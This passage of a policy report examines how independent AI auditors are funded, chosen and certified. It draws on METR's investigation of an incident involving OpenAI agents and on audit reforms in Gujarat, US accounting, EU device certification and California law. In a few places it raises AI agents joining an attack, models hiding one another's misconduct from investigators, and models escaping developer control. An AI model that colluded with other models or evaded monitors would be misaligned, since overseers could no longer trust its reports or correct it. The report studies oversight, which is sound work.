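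OpenAI answered on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

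Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. Both sides connect at least some of the dismissals with communication between OpenAI's staff and an outside safety organisation, but they disagree about whether that communication broke the rules and whether it was the true reason for the dismissals. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That fear has not fully come true, since OpenAI signed the promised contracts the following month, including one with METR.

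The effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. Anyone at OpenAI considering speaking frankly to an assessor now knows that doing so may be risky. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can defend this as a way to control sensitive information, and it would at least give staff a clear procedure. But an employee who wanted to report that her manager had switched off a monitor would probably keep quiet.

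### Six days to investigate an incident

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how little time and material an outside team may have, even when a company cooperates. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, tried to form an independent view of how OpenAI's agents had behaved.

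The evaluators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If OpenAI had held them to the original plan, they would have had to base their conclusions on records they already knew were incomplete.

Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they acknowledge that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the computing credits for the work, worth about $400,000. A California State Senate summary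 of her article adds that the analysis relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

That choice is uncomfortable because a model may share the blind spots of related models, and if models ever did hide one another's misconduct, this method would be among the first to fail. A model from another developer would be safer, but OpenAI would have to let a rival's system read its internal records. Investigators could reduce the problem by having people read a random sample of the transcripts and count the important events the agents missed.

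OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. OpenAI redacted some non-public information. The investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from redactions noted in the report. They also praised the access they eventually received.

Reuters reported that the evaluators had worried a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. To their credit, they volunteered this. Their disclosure is the clearest evidence so far that dependence on a company's goodwill can affect an evaluator that takes no fee, although nobody outside can measure how much the report changed.

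### Money, staff and permission

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies give it access and free computing credits, according to METR's *Featured Research*. These credits can be worth a lot. In March thieves used a stolen key to spend $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had granted to METR. The theft went unnoticed for weeks, partly because METR was not paying the bill, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the thieves saw nothing sensitive. Even so, a company reluctant to share secrets with evaluators could reasonably cite the theft. METR has since hired a head of security.

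In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is a large sum for a research non-profit, but much less than the $1 billion that Anthropic alone expects to put into its work with Accenture, and a tiny fraction of the trillion-dollar valuations that the leading AI companies are seeking. The evaluators are also far outnumbered. Anthropic has six METR employees on site and OpenAI will have six from Apollo, while both companies employ thousands of people and use their own models to speed up their work.

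More money would help evaluators hire people and spend longer on each question, but it would not make them fully independent. METR could have paid for the credits in the Hugging Face investigation with less than 1% of the money it had just raised, but it could not have bought access to OpenAI's offices. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

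Personal ties are harder to assess. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity, and critics could fairly ask whether evaluators who share that belief are inclined to find danger. Shared beliefs do not prove bias, and a field this small will draw many of its experts from the same circles. Still, Anthropic's definition of independence covers shares, money and operations but not personal connections, which evaluators could at least disclose.

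METR's assessments depend largely on developers' permission. Of the 22 assessments it lists, 19 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could test without permission because anyone could download the weights.

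## What has kept auditors honest in other industries?

METR depends on AI companies mainly for access. In most other industries the conflict of interest is more obvious, because the client chooses and pays the auditor.

### When an honest report pays

An auditor can gain in two ways from passing a client that ought to fail. The client stays, and the auditor saves the cost of a thorough check. Let *V* be the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, *q* the chance that an honest report would drive the client away, and *c* the money saved by skimping on the work. Against this the auditor must set the chance *p* that somebody exposes the false report, and the loss *L* in fines, damages and future business if that happens. Honesty pays when

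*p* × *L* > *q* × *V* + *c*

In an invented example, a client is worth $200,000 a year in profit for five years, so its total value, *V*, is $1 million. An honest report would lose the client 60% of the time, and skimping on the audit saves $100,000, so a false pass gains the auditor an average of $700,000 before any penalty. If exposure would cost $5 million but has a 5% chance of happening, the expected penalty is $250,000, and the false pass is still more profitable.

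Changing that would take either a $14 million penalty, which may be more than the auditor owns, or enough checking to raise the chance of exposure to 14%. But if somebody else assigns the auditor and the client cannot dismiss it, *q* falls to zero. The auditor then gains only the $100,000 from skimping, and the existing penalty is enough to deter it. Assigned auditors still need some checking. If the chance of exposure fell to 1%, the expected penalty would be only $50,000, and the auditor would do better to skip the work and invent the results.

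Not every lenient auditor makes this calculation. Some psychologists argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however honest they mean to be. If so, changing the incentives might achieve little. A trial in India tested whether changing them helps.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence. But hardly anyone checked the reports. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000,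 so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

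- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

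Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

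Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. They still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, so the reform did not end the problem. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the plants in the new one, which is good evidence that auditors can become more honest without being replaced by a different kind of person.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, puts the fall at 28%. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.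 Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Truthful reports reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them, and the dirtiest plants had the most to fear. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for plants slightly over the limit.

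Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, hint at what pay for accuracy and checks on readings each did. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose readings had recently been checked at an ordinary plant also seem to have become more accurate at such plants. The researchers think the parts depend on one another, as the inequality would suggest. Higher pay without checks, for instance, would have made a false report more profitable.

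Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the study's funders, found that officials were still reviewing reports at their desks instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. No official explained why, though 3ie suggests that money, staff and the influence of existing auditors may have played a part. The trial is weak evidence for this reduced version, because auditors may still skip plant visits if nobody checks their measurements, even when the plant cannot replace them.

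Two other Indian states considered the reform and kept their own rules. In August 2025 the national government issued rules that require random assignment, according to the legal site TaxTMI. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Enron and the accountants' overseer

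American accountants regulated themselves until 2002. Their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, ran a program in which audit firms reviewed one another's work. Each firm had some reason to be lenient, since another firm would later review it.

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and slightly more from other work for Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

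Andersen collapsed in 2002, but the risk of destroying the firm evidently did not deter the people involved. One likely reason is that a firm and its staff have different incentives. Andersen had thousands of other clients and a reputation to protect, but the partners who handled Enron stood to lose much of their own business if Enron left.

In 2002 Congress ended the auditing profession's self-regulation by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as Löhlein (2016) recounts in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises the board. Congress also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It did not require companies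 to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of such a rule.

Congress therefore made bad audits more likely to be exposed and clients less lucrative, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) compared companies that came under the new system at different times. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once oversight had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. However, investors' trust can grow faster than the accuracy of the figures, which the study did not measure.

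Companies also compare audit firms partly through the PCAOB's inspection reports, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, which covers the board's 2025 conversations with more than 250 heads of company audit committees. In August 2026 the board published better inspection results for the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Better results alone don't show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient.

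A public overseer also depends on the government that created it. Public companies and brokers fund most of the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, so no company can withhold money from an inspector it dislikes. But the SEC must approve the budget, and it cut the 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). The SEC then appointed a chairman who had spent forty years at Ernst and Young, one of the firms that the board inspects. He knows the work well, but he may share the firms' view of which regulation is excessive. By June he was planning to overhaul inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026).

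The board's penalties are also slow. It must keep investigations confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant has said firms drag cases out so the public learns of them only years later. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may take over the main role in punishing auditors, partly for this reason.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone it had declared. To sell them in Europe, it needed a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a government authorises to check medical devices. PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. Manufacturers could choose among notified bodies across the EU, so a strict body risked losing business to a more lenient one.

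TÜV Rheinland examined the implant's design documents and PIP's quality control system. EU law also allowed it to make unannounced inspections, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). At a trial in 2013, lawyers for distributors and patients complained that it had never made a surprise visit to check the implants or tested samples of them. TÜV Rheinland's lawyers answered that this was not its job. By then more than 16,000 women had had the implants removed, Medical Xpress (2013) reported, though health officials in several countries thought they were neither toxic nor a cause of cancer.

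Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should have caught the fraud in PIP's breast implants. One French court held that a thorough inspection could have discovered it and that TÜV Rheinland owed a duty to distributors as well as patients, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence then ruled that TÜV Rheinland had no obligation to take samples, as FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit* reports. In 2017 the EU's highest court found that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, as Mezher's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (2017) explains. In 2021 appeal courts in Versailles and Paris reached opposite conclusions about TÜV Rheinland's conduct. German courts dismissed every claim, in more than 240 decisions according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast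 implants* (2023).

These rulings concern legal duties and do not establish that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep a customer. An honest certifier that reads only documents can miss a fraud as easily as a corrupt one. But when clients choose their certifiers, certifiers have little reason to pay for extra tests that the law does not require and the client does not want. And if courts still disagree a decade after a scandal, a certifier cannot easily predict what a careless inspection will cost it. The EU has since changed its rules to require notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years.

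### Boiler owners who wanted to know

TÜV Rheinland belongs to a family of German testing organisations that began by inspecting steam boilers. On 28 January 1865 a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing its attendant and seriously injuring four other men. An inspector could have found the crack that caused the explosion, but the state of Baden had no regular inspections. A year later 22 business owners founded a society to inspect and insure boilers, following an example from Manchester.

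Meile der Innovationen's local history, *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, reports that few other owners joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all of them to do so. The society could then afford its first engineer, Carl Isambert. On his first tour he found many dangerous defects, including safety valves wedged shut. He found far fewer on his second, and some owners had begun to look forward to his visits. Similar societies spread across Germany, and around 1900 the German states began handing over their own inspections to them.

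According to TÜV Rheinland, Germany had 60,000 boilers and 18 explosions in 1879. Twenty years later it had 140,000 boilers and 14 explosions. The rate fell from three explosions per 10,000 boilers to one. Better steel and designs probably account for some of the drop, and TÜV Rheinland published these figures while celebrating its own anniversary.

Isambert's position differed from that of an auditor in Gujarat because a boiler owner who dismissed him for finding a crack would still have had a cracked boiler, which could destroy the factory. The owners also paid him jointly, so no single one could easily get rid of him. And a society that insured boilers would lose money if it passed bad ones. In the inequality, *q* was close to zero even without penalties. Workers bore the worst of the danger, but an explosion that killed a worker usually ruined the owner's equipment too. With breast implants,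 nearly all the harm from a false pass fell on patients, who had no part in choosing the certifier.

AI companies are in both positions. A company would suffer directly if a thief stole its model weights or if a model sabotaged its research, so it has good reason to want an honest report on those risks. It would suffer much less if a stranger used its model to attack a hospital. Audits of misuse therefore need more protection from the client's influence than audits of internal security. Stricter liability would make developers pay for more of the harm from misuse, which would put them in a position more like that of boiler owners. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it, partly because insurers could then offer lower premiums to companies that accept credible audits. They admit that AI risks may be too large and too widely shared for insurers to handle as they handle car accidents.

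### Few clients and few auditors

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because auditors were roughly interchangeable. In the first year, 42 audit firms were active in the sample, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Only a handful of organisations can assess a leading AI model in depth, and they have different specialities, so a lottery might assign one that specialises in biological weapons to examine a company's monitoring software.

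An outside body could still choose the assessor from two or three suitable candidates, so the client could not shop around. It should probably appoint the assessor for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields, because an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest rotating assessors after a fixed period, so that they do not grow too close to one company. Rotation will be hard while there are so few assessors, and Gujarat's three-year limit had not kept its auditors honest by itself.

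Having few clients increases the pressure on an auditor. An accountancy firm with a thousand clients can survive losing one, but an evaluator with four clients would lose a quarter of its work. But everyone in a small field hears about a bad report, so an evaluator's reputation should matter more. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help in concentrated markets, but point out that it was not enough in the United States, where a few large firms audited most big companies and still failed.

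Unannounced repeat checks are easier to apply to AI, since they need only one other competent team. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed 4 of 100 hacking tasks. A second team could rerun 20 of those tasks, chosen at random, and read the records of the original attempts. The model's developer would have to preserve the tested version and give both teams the same access. If the second team came from a competing evaluator, the two evaluators might go easy on each other, as accountants could under peer review. A government institute that does not sell assessments would be a better choice.

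Large penalties are harder to use. A court could take most of what a small non-profit owns and still cover only a fraction of the damage from a serious AI accident. Fear of being sued might also drive good evaluators out of a field that has too few of them.

### No settled pass mark

Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant. The limit for particles was 150 milligrams, so when an auditor reported 140 and the engineers measured 300 a few days later, everyone could see that the report was probably false. An AI evaluator that wants to please a client seldom needs to lie. It can choose an easier test, describe a worrying result as preliminary or agree to leave out an awkward question. Such a report is hard to prove wrong, so *p* stays low even if somebody checks it. Paying auditors for accuracy is hard for the same reason, because it requires a correct answer to compare with theirs. It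 could work for narrow tasks, such as finding faults that a second team has planted in a company's logs.

The boiler societies managed for years without common standards, until they agreed in 1881 on binding principles for testing materials. Their engineers relied on their own judgement, but any engineer could see that a wedged safety valve was dangerous, and nobody could hide an explosion. An overseer of AI auditors could start now by inspecting their work on factual questions, such as which version of a model a company released. It would need a written standard before inspecting judgements, such as whether a model is safe enough to launch, because otherwise its inspectors would merely replace the auditor's opinion with their own.

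Someone must also act on a bad result. If Gujarat's regulator had lacked the power to close plants, audit reports might have become more truthful without the rivers getting any cleaner.

### A common fund for AI assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. In 2025 that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. This should cover even the high level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe.

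The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members and provide initial money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set conditions for assessors, including relevant experience and good security, and approve a range of methods. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

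The plan copies two of the four parts of the Gujarat reform, outside selection and central payment, and would suit a case like Anthropic's contract with Accenture. It has no clear equivalent of the repeat readings, but the fund could add one cheaply by using part of its budget to have a second team redo a random sample of each assessor's work.

Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, unlike the levy that supports the PCAOB. A company that disliked an assessor's findings could stop paying, and the remaining members would have to decide whether to cover its share. The Forum's role is also awkward, because the companies under assessment would help write the fund's first rules. A law making contributions compulsory would solve this, but the recent cuts at the PCAOB suggest the fund would then also need protection from politicians.

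Assessors would also still depend on companies for access under the fund. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors must have enough access, but a fund cannot grant it. Each company would have to agree to admit the fund's chosen assessor, and agree on the terms of access, before knowing which assessor that would be.

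## Who decides who is qualified to audit AI?

To choose assessors, a common fund would need to know which ones were competent, but at present almost anyone can claim to audit AI. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. Some of those employees hold certificates in AI assurance, but the government found it hard to judge what the certificates were worth, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

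### People, firms or methods

A hospital that wants an outside check of a diagnostic model before buying it could look for an auditor with a personal qualification. It could also hire an accredited firm, whose competence and impartiality a national body has assessed, or ask for a certified method, such as a bias test that follows a published technical standard. None of these guarantees a good audit. A qualified auditor may work for a firm that depends on the client for income, an accredited firm may send an inexperienced auditor, and a firm may use a sound test to answer the wrong question.

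The UK government preferred to start with individual auditors because BCS, the chartered institute for IT, was already calling for registration, and other professional bodies had experience running such schemes. Audit firms could also use their employees' qualifications to attract clients.

The government had several objections to certifying audit methods. Few firms had adopted the relevant standards, most of which were new. Auditors often combine several methods to suit one client, so a certificate for one method would cover only part of the job. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. The government also feared that certificates would imply a consensus that did not exist and make it harder for auditors to improve their methods.

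Accrediting AI audit firms looked difficult because their services vary so much. A firm that checks recruitment software for discrimination has little in common with one that tests whether a model can write malware, and few standards apply to either.

Personal certification avoids these problems only to the extent that it tests general knowledge and conduct. To test auditing itself, an examiner also has to decide what a good audit looks like. The same government roadmap describes research with the Alan Turing Institute that found auditors need to understand law, risk and effects on society as well as the technology. Firms were training their own staff because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. An audit of a frontier model might also need a biologist, a security specialist and someone skilled at getting past a model's refusals. Certifying each of them would not show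 whether the team could do the work.

### The UK consortium

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to lay the foundations of a profession. BCS leads it. The other founding organisations are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith are also members, as individual experts. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group.

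The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS lists what it should produce in that time:

- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- a framework of the skills that different kinds of assurance work require
- a list of the information that auditors need for each kind of work
- recommendations on data standards, on compatibility with other countries' schemes and on the profession's future

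Certification of individuals would come later. It would probably start with AI auditing because that is the most mature part of the market, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The consortium does not appear to have published a draft of the code or the frameworks by the start of December 2026, when techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* described delivery of the government's roadmap as well under way.

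The list of information requirements could be the most useful of these for frontier audits. METR and Apollo Research had to negotiate separately over what they could see inside Anthropic and OpenAI. With a published list, an evaluator could show that a company was offering less than the work normally requires. But neither METR nor Apollo is a founding member of the consortium, which covers every kind of AI assurance. Its members' main experience is in standards, measurement and professional qualifications, so it may write rules that suit a bank's credit-scoring model better than a model that can find software flaws.

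Some members also have a commercial interest in the result. BSI sells AI audits, and BCS offers qualifications and membership to the people who would join the new profession. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, compared AI assurance with medicine and law at a conference in September, but called it "still an emerging field". She said four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. This shows demand among practitioners, who would gain from a recognised title, but it is weaker evidence that certificates would improve audits.

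### Associations, credentials and ISO certificates

Practitioners and researchers founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in 2023 to promote common standards and establish algorithmic auditing as a profession. Auditors can work without joining it.

ISACA, a long-established association that certifies auditors of computer systems, introduced a credential called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must pass an exam and already hold a recognised audit qualification. Most will therefore know how to gather evidence, keep records and handle conflicts of interest, and many already answer to a professional body. But the exam covers AI governance, operations and auditing techniques in general, so someone could presumably pass it without ever having tried to break a model's safeguards.

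A company can also seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. UKAS checks the firms that issue these certificates against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including for how competent the certifiers' auditors must be. In September 2025 seven certifiers had nearly completed UKAS's first round of accreditation and 12 more were applying. UKAS was sending assessors to watch certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

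None of these checks measures how dangerous a model is. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a certifier checks whether the company has made someone responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks by a documented procedure, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. The certifier does not have to find out whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. A company could follow its own procedure, wrongly conclude that the risk was acceptable and release the model without losing its certificate. The French implant maker PIP had a certified quality system while it was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

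The certificate still has some value, because a company that cannot say who may delay a launch is unlikely to handle a worrying test result well. But a buyer who wants to know about the model itself needs a different kind of audit.

### California's two laws

California's legislators tried repeatedly to require independent AI audits before deciding who could carry them out, and they dropped the requirement from several bills, including the one that became the state's 2025 law on frontier models. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a possible explanation from trade groups that opposed AB 1405, a bill on auditors. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. The trade groups' members had an interest in avoiding audits, but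 the complaint was largely accurate. The problem was also circular, because few firms will invest in becoming auditors until someone requires audits.

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and SB 813 creates a more selective status, the "independent verification organisation". The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

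| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | People, partnerships and corporations that assess AI for others | Auditors, including universities and non-profits, with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks |
| How they qualify | They pay a fee and describe their services, procedures and any credentials | They apply to the agency, which will judge their expertise, methods and independence |
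| Payment by the company under assessment | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but never conditional on the result |
| Main date | Registration is compulsory for covered audits from 1 January 2029 | The agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028, with no deadline for choosing anyone |
| What remains voluntary | Having an audit, unless another law requires one | Seeking the status, and hiring an organisation that has it |

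Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must register before offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so checking whether a developer had done so would probably count as a covered audit. Testing whether a model could escape its developer's control probably would not, in which case METR could continue such work without registering.

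Auditors can register without passing an exam or holding a minimum qualification, but they must list any certificates they hold. They must make sure that each audit team collectively has the necessary skills, which suits frontier work better than testing individuals would. They must also follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but many AI risks have no appropriate standards.

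The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It may not assess its own work, or assign to the audit anyone who was responsible for the audited activity as an employee of the client in the past 12 months. Accenture would have trouble meeting the first rule in a covered audit of Anthropic because the two companies have financial ties.

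Legislators weakened one of these rules before the bill passed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client until 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an individual auditor may not seek or accept such a job while working on the audit, but could accept one as soon as that work ends. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company therefore still has a reason to avoid offending it.

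Licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's independence rules. This spares them a second set of rules, and accountants have experienced disciplinary bodies. But AI companies may come to prefer large accountancy firms for covered audits because clients already know them, even where a small specialist would understand the model better.

The agency may investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Unlike the overseer of American financial auditors, it has no duty to inspect audits routinely. Complaints may be rare, since a client has little reason to report an auditor that was too lenient. However, the law protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct.

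Applicants under SB 813 will have to show more, including which tests and measurements they propose to use. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance over poor cybersecurity or misleading reports. Each approved organisation will report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

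An early version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The final law has no such presumption, so a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. This protects victims when a certifier is lenient, but it gives developers much less reason to hire a strict one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

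Legislators also dropped a planned commission on AI standards. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. The agency will instead convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but they will be helping to choose who audits their employers.

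Neither law gives auditors a right of access to a company's models or records, though AB 1405 helps readers by requiring auditors to disclose serious gaps in what they saw. A draft federal bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would go much further, requiring large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year and show it unredacted records. Whoever issued the licences would have real power over the market.

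### Can AI work become a profession?

Registers and codes have worked in medicine partly because of conditions that AI may not share. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher on data ethics, observed that AI ethics codes had converged on principles much like those of medicine, but argued that AI developers lacked what makes such principles effective for doctors.

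Doctors broadly share the aim of serving their patients' health, whereas AI developers work for companies whose aims may conflict with the interests of the people their systems affect. Doctors also owe duties directly to their patients, while engineers are obligated mainly to their employers and may never meet anyone their models harm.

Medicine has also had a long time to work out what its principles require in particular cases, with the help of ethics committees, case reviews and professional boards. "Do no harm" gives an engineer little help in deciding whether to release a model's weights. A doctor who breaks the rules can face a lawsuit or lose the right to practise, whereas AI developers have no comparable system of professional accountability. Reading the ACM code made no measurable difference to developers' decisions in the experiment, which fits this argument, although the experiment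 was about software engineering in general.

Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and BCS would require AI practitioners to register professionally. An engineer who could lose her licence might have a reason to refuse an order. But her employer's aims could still differ from those of its users, and a company could move the work to a country that required no licence.

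One reply is that auditing can become a profession even if AI development does not. Auditors have a narrower job than developers, and they can share the aim of describing a system accurately, whatever its maker hopes to achieve. Legislators can create accountability by statute, as California has begun to do. Accountancy also provides a precedent, since accountants accept duties to the public even though their clients pay them. Enron's collapse showed that a written duty is not enough, but the duty gave regulators a standard to enforce.

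The reply is weakest on tested methods, because auditors can check a company's records but have no settled way to test for a model's hidden tendencies. So a profession could form fairly soon around checks on facts and conduct, while much of the work on the most serious risks would still be research. Even a mature profession would only report on what companies had built, and someone else would have to stop a dangerous release.

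### Certify now or wait

The case for waiting to certify auditors is that a certificate can make a bad method look respectable. A World Privacy Forum report cited by the UK government found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. If an exam had taught those measurements, certified auditors would have kept using them and clients would have had less reason to object. Medicine had the same problem, since physicians had licensing bodies for centuries while they were still bleeding their patients. Established firms also tend to help write the exams and may favour the methods they already sell.

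But waiting has drawbacks too. Buyers cannot easily tell a careful auditor from a careless one, so the careless one can win work by charging less. Opponents of compulsory audits can keep pointing to the lack of qualified people. In the meantime, AI companies decide who is qualified, because evaluators such as METR and Apollo can work inside them only by invitation.

It is probably better to regulate auditors' conduct now and leave their methods open. Rules can require auditors to disclose who pays them, keep their evidence, avoid judging their own work and state what they could not examine, even before the science of AI evaluation is mature. Certificates for particular technical skills could follow, provided they expired after a year or two and depended on a practical test, such as finding faults that examiners had planted in a model or its logs. An auditor who relied on an outdated method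 would fail the next test.

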